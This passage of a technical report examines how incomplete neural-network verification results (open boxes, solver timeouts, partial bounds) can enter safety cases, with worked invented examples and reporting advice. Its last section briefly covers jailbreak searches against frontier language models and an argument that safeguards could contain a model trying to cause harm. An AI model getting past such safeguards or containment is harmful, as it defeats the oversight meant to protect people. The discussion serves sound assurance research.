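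If all the uncertain quantities are real numbers, such as mass, searches for the lower bound on μ may find no solution, which leaves a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds. Engineers also often calculate μ at a list of separate frequencies. Upper bounds at those frequencies don't rule out a narrow peak between them, so a sound proof needs a bound that covers whole intervals of frequency.

Traditional flight clearance relies mainly on a lower bound on the worst case. Engineers test a grid of flight conditions with the uncertain quantities set to their extreme values, and look at the worst result. They also require a stability margin. Like the longest measured running time, the worst result on the grid may understate the true worst case, which can lie between the points tested. In 2002, a European research group published a comparison of this approach with μ analysis and other methods.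 Aviation rules require adequate stability but do not prescribe μ analysis, so a proved upper bound is one of several kinds of evidence that can be used.

### Why the covered part is enough

In each field, an incomplete analysis can support approval if a separate argument shows that what it has covered is enough:

| Field | What the analysis proves | Why that may be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | no failure within N cycles | all relevant behaviour appears within N cycles |
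| Aviation software | some of the requirements | other proofs, tests or reviews cover the rest |
| Execution time | an upper bound on running time | the bound is below the deadline |
| Flight control | an upper bound on μ | the bound is below 1 at every frequency |

The arguments for execution time and flight control are the simplest, because the engineer only has to compare a valid bound with a threshold. A partial bound on a network's margin can work the same way if the claim tolerates a violation as large as the bound allows.

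The argument from chip design is harder to apply to neural networks. Chip engineers can count the slots in a queue and work out when it will be full, but engineers can't similarly work out from a network's weights where failures must stop. Showing that the inputs the proof leaves unresolved don't matter would take evidence from outside the proof, such as a limit on how often they occur in service or a safe fallback.

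## How an unfinished result enters a safety argument

When the required threshold lies between the lower and upper bounds, a partial result neither proves nor disproves the safety claim. An engineer can then weaken the claim, count every unresolved input as a failure, test the unresolved inputs, prevent the system from encountering them, or record the remaining doubt and accept it.

The earlier invented example, in which a verifier divided a network's inputs into boxes, shows how these options differ. The proved boxes account for 89.9% of use, the refuted boxes for 0.1% and the open boxes for 10.0%, so the probability of a violation in service is between 0.1% and 10.1%. Suppose there are 200 open boxes, each accounting for 0.05% of use, and the safety case now needs the probability to be at most 1%.

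### Five ways to treat the open boxes

The engineer could weaken the claim from 1% to 10.1%, which the proofs already support. But other parts of the safety case rely on 1%, so the engineer would have to find out whether the wider system can tolerate about ten times as many violations.

British nuclear engineers faced this problem in the early 1990s with the Sizewell B reactor. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recount in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the software in its primary protection system was originally supposed to fail on at most one in 10,000 demands (occasions on which the system has to act). Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then showed that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. The regulators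 accepted the weaker figure, and later testing supported it. The review justified the new requirement by analysing what the plant needed. Without such an analysis, an engineer has no such justification for lowering a requirement to whatever the verifier managed to prove.

Counting unknown as failed keeps the 1% requirement and treats every open box as a violation, as the spectrum auction did with its timeouts. The upper end of the bracket is 10.1%, so the network fails. If the proofs are sound, this rule never passes an unsafe network, but it can reject a safe one. If the open boxes contain violations at the same rate as the settled ones, the true figure is about 0.11%.

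Testing the open boxes takes surprisingly little work here. The refuted boxes use up 0.1% of the 1% allowance, so the violation rate inside the open boxes can be as high as

(1% − 0.1%) / 10% = 9%.

If more than 9% of inputs in the open boxes violated the property, the chance that 49 random inputs from those boxes would all satisfy it would be below 0.91⁴⁹, or just under 1%. So 49 tests without a violation support the claim with 99% confidence. Without the proofs, the engineer would need 459 such tests across the whole input space, and more than a third of such 459-test sets would include at least one of the known violations. If more computation lets the verifier prove half of the open boxes, 24 tests are enough.

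The test inputs must be a random sample of the inputs in those boxes that the system receives in operation, so they cannot support a claim about attackers, who choose their inputs.

Restricting operation means adding the run-time guard described earlier, which sends 10.1% of inputs to a fallback. The fallback may then violate the property on up to 9.9% of the inputs it receives. Zhao and colleagues suggest a second classifier, simple enough for formal verification, as a possible fallback. They also describe deploying a system with operating restrictions and relaxing them as confidence grows. With a map of boxes, the engineer can relax them in small steps, because each newly proved box lets the network handle another 0.05% of inputs.

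The remaining option is to leave the open boxes in the safety case as a defeater that nobody has refuted, and to argue that the doubt is small enough to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, sort such doubts into four grades:

- **Significant:** a single doubt exceeds the acceptable risk, so the developer must eliminate or mitigate it.
- **Minor:** a single doubt is acceptable, but many together might not be.
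- **Manageable:** a group of minor doubts is small enough in number and total severity to accept.
- **Negligible:** even many such doubts together do not matter.

Their example of a minor doubt closely resembles an unfinished verification. An automatic analyser could not decide some proof obligations, so people have to review them, and "10 might be OK, but not 100". In the network example, each open box could add at most 0.05% to the violation rate, so each is a minor doubt. The remaining allowance of 0.9% covers 18 of them, so the engineer has to deal with at least 182 of the 200 boxes in some other way before accepting the rest.

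### Whether a fruitless search is evidence

An unfinished result often has no map of boxes. Suppose a verifier has run for ten hours on a single yes-or-no property and found neither a proof nor a counterexample. People disagree about whether this should increase confidence that the property holds.

Sceptics answer that a search may fail only because it was weak. Feakins and colleagues object to safety cases that present an advanced AI system as safe because its developer cannot find problems with it at deployment. They argue that in aerospace, testing is only one part of the case, and an engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development. Another reason for caution is that a ten-hour run of the leading verifier may include very little searching for counterexamples.

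The opposing view is that a failed search is evidence if it would probably have found a counterexample had one existed. Bayes' rule shows how strong that evidence is. Let p be the confidence in the property before the run, t the share of true properties on which the solver times out, and f the share of false ones. Then

confidence after a timeout = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

Two invented solvers, both starting from 95% confidence, give opposite results:

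| | True properties that time out | False properties that time out | Confidence after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver 1 | 10% | 40% | 82.6% |
| Solver 2 | 50% | 5% | 99.5% |

Solver 1 proves most true properties in time, so a timeout is evidence against the property. A timeout from Solver 2 is evidence for the property, because that solver struggles with proofs but finds nearly all counterexamples. Whether a timeout counts for or against the property depends only on whether t is larger than f. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the logarithm of a ratio like t/f, a measure due to the statistician I. J. Good, for judging how well evidence separates true claims from false ones.

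Tjeng and colleagues verified the digit classifier LP_d-CNN_A with three solvers. One of them, GLPK, timed out on 292 of the 9,562 robust images (3.1%) and 88 of the 438 vulnerable ones (20%). For that network and solver, a timeout therefore lowered the chance that a random image was robust from 95.6% to 76.8%.

These rates are available only because another solver eventually settled every image. Usually some cases stay open, and they may differ from the solved ones. Suppose a longer run settles 60 of 100 timeouts and finds that the property is true in 57 of them. That is 95% of the settled cases, but the share across all 100 timeouts could be anywhere from 57% to 97%, because the other 40 are still open. Solved cases used to estimate the rate among open ones should at least involve the same solver and time limit, and similar networks and properties.

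A search can also appear successful because it is faulty. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) model the probability that the oracle, the mechanism that decides whether each test has passed, is wrong. In one case, an expert is 99.6% confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. After 17,921 tests with no reported failures, that confidence drops to 66.8%. The expert's suspicion that the oracle is faulty rises from 0.6% to 47%, because a faulty oracle could also explain the lack of failures. Littlewood and Wright found this case by searching for unusual sets of beliefs, and they take no position on whether real experts hold them.

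If an adversarial attack never succeeds, the network may be robust or the attack may be broken. Running the attack on a similar network with known counterexamples would help tell which.

### Arguments with two legs

Littlewood and Wright mainly wanted to know how much a proof adds to testing. Their claim is that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. One leg of the argument is 4,602 tests without a failure, which would give 99% confidence in the claim if all the assumptions behind the tests were correct. The other leg is a formal verification of the system against its specification. Either leg could be flawed, because the specification, the oracle or the verification might be wrong.

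The benefit of the second leg depends heavily on the expert's initial beliefs:

| | Doubt with proof alone | Doubt with tests alone | Doubt with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of beliefs | 12% | 12% | 4.5% |
| Another set | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% |

The legs do not fail independently, partly because a mistake in the specification can mislead both the proof and the oracle. If the legs did fail independently, the doubts would multiply, leaving only 1.4% in the first row. When Littlewood and Wright assumed that errors in the proof and the oracle nearly always occur together, adding a successful proof to the tests slightly increased the doubt.

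The 49 tests of the open boxes share this weakness because they check the same property as the proofs, so they cannot show that the property itself is wrong. A test that measures the outcome in another way, such as a simulated flight that records how close two aircraft come, would be more independent.

The model covers only verifications that succeed, so a run that times out cannot simply replace the proof leg. An engineer would have to include the timeout as weaker evidence, using how often the solver times out on true properties and how often it does so on false ones.

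### Probability of perfection

Safety-critical systems often have two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. If each channel fails on one demand in 1,000, the rate at which both fail together is usually higher than the one in a million that independent failures would give, because demands that are difficult for one channel tend to be difficult for the other.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplication is valid. Channel A is complex and sometimes fails. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it never fails in a way that matters for safety. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand and p_B the probability that B is not perfect. They assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does. Then

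probability that the system fails ≤ p_A × p_B.

The probabilities can be multiplied because perfection is a property of the whole channel, so knowing that B is imperfect gives no information about whether A will fail on a particular demand.

In practice, assessors have to estimate both numbers, and one misunderstanding of the requirements could make both estimates too optimistic. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for faults common to both channels, which gives

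probability that the system fails ≤ C + P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates. They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, and consider random testing a credible way to support values of P_A down to about one in 10,000.

With this formula, an unproved property can still count as evidence. Suppose channel B is a small network and a single property rules out all its dangerous failures. Suppose also that tests show channel A fails on one demand in 1,000. If a timeout leaves 82.6% confidence that the property holds, P_B is 17.4%, and the bound for the whole system is about 1.8 in 10,000. If it leaves 99.5% confidence, the bound is about 1.5 in 100,000. Both bounds are much lower than channel A's failure rate, but they are only as reliable as the timeout rates used to calculate them.

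A counterexample is much more damaging. Littlewood and Rushby hold that any fault found in channel B defeats the claim that it is perfect, and that the developer must then replace the channel. The network with 200 open boxes therefore cannot be channel B, because the verifier has already refuted the property on 0.1% of its use. It could still be channel A, with a small, fully verified monitor as channel B. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect", which might suit a network whose refuted and open shares are tiny.

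### From verified regions to a failure rate

Engineers often have to turn a statement such as "99% confident that the failure probability is below one in 100,000" into a single number for a larger calculation. Bishop and colleagues derive the most pessimistic number that fits it. Suppose that an expert has a doubt x that the failure probability is below y. In the worst case, the probability is exactly y if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

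(1 − x)·y + x = x + y − xy.

With x = 0.01 and y = 0.00001, this is about 1%. Nearly all of that comes from the doubt, x, so a stronger claim with the same confidence would hardly help. Bishop and colleagues had seen engineers argue that high confidence in one in 100,000 made it safe to assume one in 1,000. With 99% confidence and no other evidence, the cautious figure is about one in 100, ten times the engineers' figure.

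Operation without failures lowers the figure quickly, because a system that always fails would fail on the first demand. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the same worst-case reasoning gives about 0.0014% instead of 1%. This method, called conservative Bayesian inference, needs only one or two statements from the expert about the failure probability and uses worst-case assumptions for everything else.

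Zhao and colleagues use it to connect robustness proofs to a claim about reliability:

1. Verify regions around known inputs, and add up the share of use that falls outside them. Call this share ε.
2. Count every input outside the regions as an error, so that the error rate is at most ε.
3. Estimate the confidence θ that this bound is correct. The verifier might have a bug, or a changed image inside a region might really deserve a different label.
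4. Update the result with data from operation.

They describe step 3 as an open challenge. It may require expert judgement and statistics on how often verification tools are wrong.

In the running example, ε is 10.1%. With θ at 99%, the worst-case formula gives a failure rate of 11.0%. Further operation without failures can bring this down towards 10.1% but never below it. The expert has said only that the rate is probably no higher than 10.1%, so it could be exactly 10.1%, and the method always assumes the worst case. The reliability claim therefore can't give a failure rate lower than the unresolved share.

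To get below that floor, the assessor needs further justification, such as some prior confidence that the rate is below 1% or that the network is perfect. The method can combine several statements of prior confidence. Testing the open boxes directly also avoids the floor, because it gives information about the part that the proofs leave out.

### Putting numbers on a whole argument

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, assessors first check that each claim follows logically from the claims below it, then deal with every defeater, and only then estimate numerically how confident they are in each part. A safety case with unfinished parts isn't ready for that last step, so those parts need some treatment first.

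The result depends greatly on how the supporting claims relate to one another. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with three supporting claims, held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

| Relation between the claims | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their doubts may be related | subtract the sum of the doubts from 100% | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
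| Each covers a separate, equal part of the risk | take the average | 85% |
| Each supports the whole claim, with independent doubts | multiply the doubts, and subtract from 100% | 99.7% |

(For the average, the percentages express confidence in each claim within its own part of the risk.)

Doubts about independence can cancel the benefit of having several kinds of evidence. In another example, testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis gives 90%, which combine to 99.5% if the two are independent. But if the assessors are only 90% sure that the two kinds of evidence are independent and sufficient, the combined figure falls to 89.5%, which is lower than the figure for testing alone.

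In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve proposed techniques for NASA. For nine of them, they found counterexamples in which the technique gave an implausible result. Proponents had usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study. Graydon and Holloway conclude that the techniques need further validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether to field a critical system.

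One kind of counterexample has many strong claims and a single very weak one. The 2017 aircraft study can illustrate this with invented confidence levels. If an assessor is 99% confident in each of the 41 networks with a proof and 50% confident in each of the four without one, averaging gives 94.6%, which looks reassuring even though four proofs are missing. Multiplying the confidence levels gives 4%. Adding up the doubts gives more than 100%, which leaves zero confidence.

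Averages can also change when an assessor merely divides the argument differently. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method prevents such results because the logical check comes first, and a very weak claim would fail that check before anyone averaged it with the others. They call the splitting example contrived, because each smaller piece of evidence would normally justify less confidence. They use the numbers to find weak spots, compare arguments and decide where more effort is worthwhile. They no longer recommend general use of their earlier rules, multiplying confidences and adding doubts, because in a large argument these push confidence in the top claim close to zero. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) had already argued that no single measurement can capture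 confidence in a safety case.

The reply addresses the counterexamples better than the demand for validation. An assessor must still judge whether a weak claim fails the logical check, and Bloomfield and Rushby support their new rules with worked examples, the kind of evidence that Graydon and Holloway found insufficient. But the splitting problem does not affect the boxes in a verified input space. Each box is weighted by how often its inputs occur, so dividing a box leaves the total weight unchanged.

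High confidence is hard to reach even in small arguments. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examined a claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount, the claim depended on detecting every new kind of cyberattack within a day, updating the safety case within five more days, and taking the system offline within one more day. The estimated confidence in these steps was 48%, 81% and 56%. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeed, so the overall confidence is their product, 22%.

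### One failure in a billion hours

Bishop and colleagues mention a controversial requirement that some flight-critical systems in commercial aircraft have a failure probability of one in a billion per hour. Even a very good verification result can fall far short of such a target.

To support it by testing alone with 99% confidence, engineers would need about 4.6 billion hours without a failure. If proofs cover part of the operating time, the tests can concentrate on the rest, and the number of hours falls in proportion:

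| Operating time without a proof | Test hours without a failure | Equivalent in years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.6 billion | 525,000 |
| 10% | 460 million | 52,500 |
| 1% | 46 million | 5,250 |
| 0.0001% | 4,600 | 0.5 |

Each tenfold reduction in the unresolved share reduces the required testing tenfold. But even an unresolved share of 1%, an excellent result for many of the networks described earlier, would leave thousands of years of tests. Running simulators in parallel could shorten the calendar time, but the claim would also depend on how accurate the simulators are. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, acknowledges the difficulty of demonstrating such high reliability by probabilistic testing.

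A finished proof doesn't close the distance either, because the proof itself might be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for including that possibility. If P is the confidence that the argument is correct, then

overall risk = P × (risk if it is correct) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is not).

Suppose that P is 99.97%, roughly the share of correct answers from the winner of the 2026 verification contest, and that the system would fail once in 1,000 hours if the proof were wrong. The second term alone is then about three in ten million per hour, 300 times the target. The contest rate is only a crude guide to the reliability of any particular proof. A certificate and an independent checker could raise P considerably, but P would have to exceed 99.9999% to meet the target in this example.

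Safety cases can still make use of a partial proof, because a violation of one network's property need not cause an accident. Suppose that the unproved situations take up 1% of flight hours, that the network violates its property in one out of 100 of those hours, and that a backup fails to correct the violation once in 1,000 times. The accident rate is then

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001 = one in ten million per hour.

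This is still 100 times too high. Meeting the target would take a backup that fails at most once in 100,000 times, even in the situations that are hardest for the network. Littlewood and Rushby report that UK assessors commonly reject claims stronger than about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for any system, so such a backup would be at the limit of what they accept.

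## What a report of partial bounds should state

An assessor reviewing a partial bound usually sees only the verification team's write-up. If it omits the failed runs, the time limit or the exact inputs covered, the assessor can't tell whether the bound supports the claim. For half a century, optimisation researchers have debated what such write-ups should contain, and much of their advice applies to verification.

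### Advice from optimisation

*Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (2021) traces calls for reporting standards to a 1971 paper by J. P. Ignizio. In *Reporting computational experiments in mathematical programming* (1978), Crowder, Dembo and Mulvey recommended standards for their field. *On Reporting Computational Experiments with Mathematical Software* (1979) did the same for mathematical software, which had no such standards.

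*MPS Guidelines for Reporting Results of Computational Experiments*, by Lustig and Saltzman, recounts that a committee revised the reporting standards after claims about Karmarkar's algorithm, a method for linear programs published in 1984. The revised version, by Nash, Jackson and colleagues (1991), rests on three principles: the results must justify the claims, the details must be sufficient for others to reproduce the results, and the referee has no duty to reproduce them. The last principle suits safety cases too, since an assessor shouldn't have to rerun months of computation.

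Longer checklists followed, and *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) covers eight topics, from clearly stated goals to guaranteed reproducibility. Network verification has no equivalent, and König finds no commonly agreed evaluation protocol. Researchers typically test a new verifier on a few benchmarks, often created for that purpose, and it is often unclear how they chose the older verifiers they compare it with. Researchers therefore claim that several different methods are the state of the art, although nobody has compared these methods directly.

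The optimisation checklists mostly help readers compare solvers, but a safety case uses the result to support a claim about the network. In the table, "guidance" marks items from the checklists, and "inference" marks items inferred from how a safety case uses a bound.

| Item | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Property, input set and network version | The proof covers nothing else | guidance |
| Threshold, and when the team set it | A threshold chosen to fit the result proves little | inference |
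| Both bounds, and which one the claim uses | Only one end can support a safety claim | inference |
| Counts of proved, refuted, timed-out and crashed runs | Every unfinished run widens the bracket | guidance on reporting failures; the split is inference |
| Limits, hardware, software versions and settings | Others can repeat the run | guidance |
| Tolerances, and whether the bound is certain or statistical | A thin margin may be a rounding error | inference |
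| Bounds at several times during the run | They suggest whether more time would help | guidance |
| Saved counterexamples and certificates | Others can check them without a new search | guidance on saving solutions; certificates are inference |
| Other radii, properties and test sets tried | The published result may be the most flattering one | inference, from guidance on full reporting |
| Assumptions about the unresolved part | The conclusion may depend on them | inference |

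### What the bound covers

The description of the input set must specify the denominator of every percentage. König notes that the image benchmarks in the 2022 verification contest left out images that the network misclassified. If a network labels 95% of images correctly and a verifier proves 90% of those robust, only 85.5% of all images are both correctly labeled and proved robust. The error rate under attack can therefore be as high as 14.5%, rather than 10%.

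Reporting a gap instead of the two bounds loses information. *When Solvers Get Moody* (2026), which measures how much integer-programming solvers vary in performance, caps each relative gap at 100%. In the earlier example with two ReLUs, the gap was 250% in the undecided case and 500% in the refuted one, so this cap would reduce both to 100%.

In *Designing and Reporting on Computational Experiments with Heuristic Methods*, Barr, Golden and colleagues (1995) consider a gap of 20% to 30% probably too wide to be useful. That rule of thumb doesn't apply to safety claims, since the same example includes a proved case with a gap of 83%.

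Some bounds hold only with a stated probability. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives up a little confidence to get tighter bounds, and its method left no query unknown on two image benchmarks. The paper's results table lists the confidence level next to the counts of safe, unsafe and unknown queries. Without the confidence level, a reader could mistake a statistical result for a proof.

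### Why runs stopped

Troxell and colleagues observe that analyses generally stop at counting timeouts, without explaining why they occurred. The label "timeout" can also cover different problems. König gave CPU-based verifiers an hour and 3 GB of memory per query and recorded how each run failed. The table covers 2,500 queries about ReLU networks for MNIST and includes a second test in which nnenum had ten times as much memory.

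| Verifier | Timed out | Out of memory | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 697 | 4 | 0 |
| nnenum, 3 GB | 0 | 746 | 0 |
| nnenum, 30 GB | 667 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurify | 452 | 177 | 1,000 |

All these failures widen the bracket in the same way, but they need different remedies. Buying more memory would settle only about a tenth of nnenum's 746 memory failures. Many of Neurify's failures came from image formats that it couldn't read, so they are no evidence that those queries were hard.

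### Time limits and progress

Johnson (2001), in *A Theoretician's Guide to the Experimental Analysis of Algorithms*, objects to using running time as a stopping rule, because an hour on a faster machine gives different results. Johnson recommends stopping after a fixed number of steps, such as branchings, and reporting the time as well. The objection is less serious for a sound bound, which remains true even though a faster machine may produce a tighter one. The number of subproblems is still worth recording, because it helps a reviewer with other hardware repeat roughly the same search.

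An hour can also represent very different amounts of computing, depending on the hardware. At cloud prices, König's GPU machine cost about 47 times as much per hour as the CPU machine, so König also counted the queries that the GPU-based verifiers could solve in a 47th of an hour, or about 77 seconds. On the MNIST queries, α,β-CROWN solved 2,245 in that time and only two more in the full hour. A reader who knew only the one-hour limit might expect a second hour to solve more.

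Recording both bounds at a few points during the run would prevent this mistake. Barr and colleagues recommend graphs of solution quality against time, and *Time-Fair Benchmarking for Metaheuristics* (2025) includes such curves in its checklist, along with random seeds, hardware and tuning effort. A verification team should also note how long the tool searched for counterexamples, since the leading verifier may search for them only at the start of a run.

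Barr and colleagues mention several published results that other researchers could not replicate. The solutions behind them were unavailable, so nobody could tell whether the reported values were correct or typing errors. In verification, the equivalent of a solution is the incumbent for each query, which is only 3,072 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image.

Johnson suggests that programs document their own results by writing the software version, machine, date and settings to the output file and naming every value in it. If a verifier also saved its current bounds to that file every minute, a crash would erase at most a minute of progress.

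### Stopping whenever the team likes

A sound dual bound is an anytime bound, so it holds even if the team stops the run because the bound has just passed its threshold.

An ordinary p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no real effect, does not account for repeated testing. When there is no effect, a researcher who tests once and accepts any p-value below 0.05 has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Testing after every batch of data and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 raises that chance to about 14% with five equally spaced tests and 19% with ten.

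Any statistical evidence in the record has the same weakness. In the earlier example with 200 open boxes, 49 random tests without a violation supported the claim with 99% confidence. Suppose the team draws a new set of 49 inputs whenever a test fails, up to five sets in total. If the true violation rate is exactly at the limit, the chance of getting a clean set rises from 1% to nearly 5%. Some statistical methods account for repeated testing, but the team has to plan for it in advance.

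A team can safely stop partway through a list of test images only if it counts the images it hasn't tried as unresolved. If it planned to verify 1,000 images and stopped after 600 because the results looked good, at least 400 would be unresolved.

### Choosing what to report

Soundness also gives no protection against selective reporting. Consider an invented classifier that reads speed-limit signs, tested on 1,000 random photographs. Its safety case needs an error rate of at most 5% when each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by up to two steps. The team tries four radii:

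| Radius | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 975 | 10 | 15 | 1.0% to 2.5% |
| 2 steps | 930 | 16 | 54 | 1.6% to 7.0% |
| 3 steps | 780 | 25 | 195 | 2.5% to 22.0% |
| 4 steps | 510 | 40 | 450 | 4.0% to 49.0% |

If the team published only the first row, it could truthfully write that it had proved 97.5% of the photographs robust and that the error rate was well below 5%. At the radius the claim needs, the question is still open. A counterexample at one step also counts at two, so the first row proves an error rate of at least 1% there, but it sets no upper limit. (Proofs carry over the other way, from larger radii to smaller ones.)

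Real networks show the same decline. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) reports that networks produced by traditional adversarial training become harder to verify as the radius grows, although its own training method largely avoids this.

The radius can also change which verifier looks most useful. König tested nine radii between 0.004 and 0.04, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. At 0.012, Marabou solved 20 MNIST queries that no other CPU-based verifier could, which put it third of five. Across all nine radii, it solved 784 such queries, almost twice as many as the next-best verifier.

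Choosing which test images to report after verifying them causes a different bias. Suppose 7% of photographs are refuted or unresolved in the long run, and the team verifies five random sets of 200. The best of the five sets will show about 5% on average. If the team reports only that set, the classifier will often appear to meet its target, even though every verdict is correct.

Contest benchmarks are not random samples either. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark built from Konstantin Kaulen's 60,000 robustness queries, which were sorted by running time into four groups, one of them for timeouts. Grouping the queries this way helps a contest cover a range of difficulty, but it can change the proportion of timeouts. Only 5% of the original queries timed out, while timeouts would make up 25% of a benchmark that drew equally from the four groups.

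Kaulen and colleagues explain that in 2025 a benchmark entered the main track only if at least half the participating teams voted for it. Teams may prefer benchmarks their tools handle well, so the share solved in that track is a poor guide to how often a verifier will finish on a new network.

Barr and colleagues call it "unethical" to make long runs and then devise a self-serving stopping rule. The same objection applies to a team that decides a dual bound of −0.15 is tolerable only after obtaining it. Changing the requirement can be legitimate, as when the researchers in the aircraft study decided that one of their properties was too strict. The record should then include the original property, its result and the reason for the change.

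The simplest safeguard is to fix the property, radius, test images, threshold and time limit before the first run, and to list every other run. The 2025 contest similarly required teams to choose their tool settings before the organisers released the final test sets. Johnson's principle of reporting the full story covers results that conflict with the author's conclusions. Extending it to unused radii and properties is a small inference.

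### A completed record

This record covers the speed-limit classifier at a radius of two steps. All the entries are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Network | ONNX file, version 4, with checksum |
| Property | correct label after any change of up to 2 steps per colour value |
| Input set | 1,000 random photographs from road recordings, including any that the network mislabels |
| Threshold | error rate of at most 5%, set before the first run |
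| Outcomes | 930 proved, 16 refuted, 47 timed out, 5 out of memory, 2 crashed |
| Error rate on these photographs | 1.6% to 7.0%; the claim uses the upper end |
| With sampling error | 0.9% to 8.3%, at 95% confidence |
| Limits | 600 seconds per photograph, on one GPU with 24 GB of memory; software versions and settings in the log |
| Progress | upper end 12.1% after 10 seconds, 8.0% after 100 and 7.0% after 600; lower end unchanged after 10 seconds |
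| Tolerances | each proof needs a margin of at least 0.001, to allow for differences between the model and the deployed code; tests support this allowance, but no proof does |
| Checks | all 16 counterexamples confirmed by replay; 880 proofs confirmed by a separate checker; upper end 12.0% if only those proofs count |
| Other runs | radii of 1, 3 and 4 steps, with results attached; no other properties or photographs |
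| Unresolved photographs | all 54 counted as errors |
| Conclusion | 5% claim neither proved nor refuted |

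## What carries over to large language models

The speed-limit classifier chooses from a fixed list of signs, so its developers can state exactly what counts as an error. A large language model writes text, and the most important claims about it concern behaviour such as helping someone build a weapon or deceiving a user. Developers of the most capable models support such claims mainly by searching for failures, and no published safety case for one of these models appears to rely on a proved bound.

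### What frontier developers rely on

In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explained why proofs had not seemed necessary. Models at that time lacked the capabilities to cause the most severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so a developer could argue from tests of what a model could do. AISI expected that much more capable models might need other kinds of argument. It also observed that most frontier developers did not use formal proofs, and said it was unclear whether proofs could scale to their models.

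Feakins and colleagues cite two arguments that researchers at AISI have since sketched. One is that the model cannot carry out a harmful task, such as a new kind of cyberattack. The other is that safeguards would contain the model even if it tried to cause harm. Both depend mostly on evidence gathered once the model exists. Feakins and colleagues would also expect a record of earlier decisions, such as changes to training that limit what a model can do with dangerous materials.

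Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, from October 2026, gives a recent example of such evidence. Anthropic uses classifiers to block misuse related to chemical and biological weapons, and pays bounties to outsiders who find jailbreaks (ways past these safeguards). In February it set a goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as the hundreds of bounty participants combined. It built an automated system, compared it with the bounty programs that ran between April and September, and recorded the goal as completed on October 6.

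A jailbreak is a counterexample, but a search that finds none does not provide a dual bound. AISI points out that this kind of negative evidence needs an argument that the search was reliable. Anthropic's comparison of what outsiders and the automated system found helps support that argument. It can reveal weaknesses that outsiders found and the system missed, but not those that both missed.

### Memory and attention

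Extending solver bounds to large language models is hard, partly because of their size. Standard bound propagation needs the network's weights and the coefficients of its bounds to fit on one GPU. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, a single layer with about 1.07 billion weights took up 4 GB, and bounding the network for a batch of 2,048 inputs took 26.8 GB. A model with a trillion parameters has almost a thousand times as many weights as that layer.

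Splitting the calculation between two GPUs halved the memory needed on each, but it required cruder arithmetic, which moved the bounds by more than 700 on a six-layer network. Splitting only the stored weights left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory by 34% to 39%. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes α took up more memory than the weights, so spreading the weights over more GPUs would not reduce memory use enough.

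Language models also contain attention layers, which let each token draw on earlier ones. For the current token, an attention head computes a query vector q. For every token it can draw on, it computes a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. It then calculates

sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d,  aⱼ = e^(sⱼ)/Σₗ e^(sₗ),  output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ,

where d is the length of the query vector. The weights aⱼ add up to 1, and a token with a higher score contributes more to the output.

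*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that the difficulty comes from the product of query and key, not from the exponentials. Suppose a query and a key both equal an input x between −1 and 1. Their product, x², lies between 0 and 1, but a method that bounds the two separately allows anything from −1 to 1. Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard if the query can vary, even for a single head with two tokens, but a computer can find it efficiently if the query is fixed.

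Ataei also derives bounds whose error shrinks with the square of the allowed change. If the change becomes ten times smaller, the output can move about a tenth as far, but the error falls to about a hundredth. With interval bounds, the error falls only to about a tenth, so the bound stays just as loose relative to the movement. On all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, the new bounds were tighter than those of two standard bound-propagation methods, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. These results cover one head at a time. A bound for the whole model would have to carry the errors through 12 blocks of attention and other layers.

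### The largest transformers with useful bounds

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports non-trivial bounds for what appear to be the largest transformers that have them. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. A language model first turns each token into a vector. The researchers allowed every number in these vectors to change slightly, then calculated how often some feature of the model's behaviour was certain to stay the same. The upper limits in the table come from attacks.

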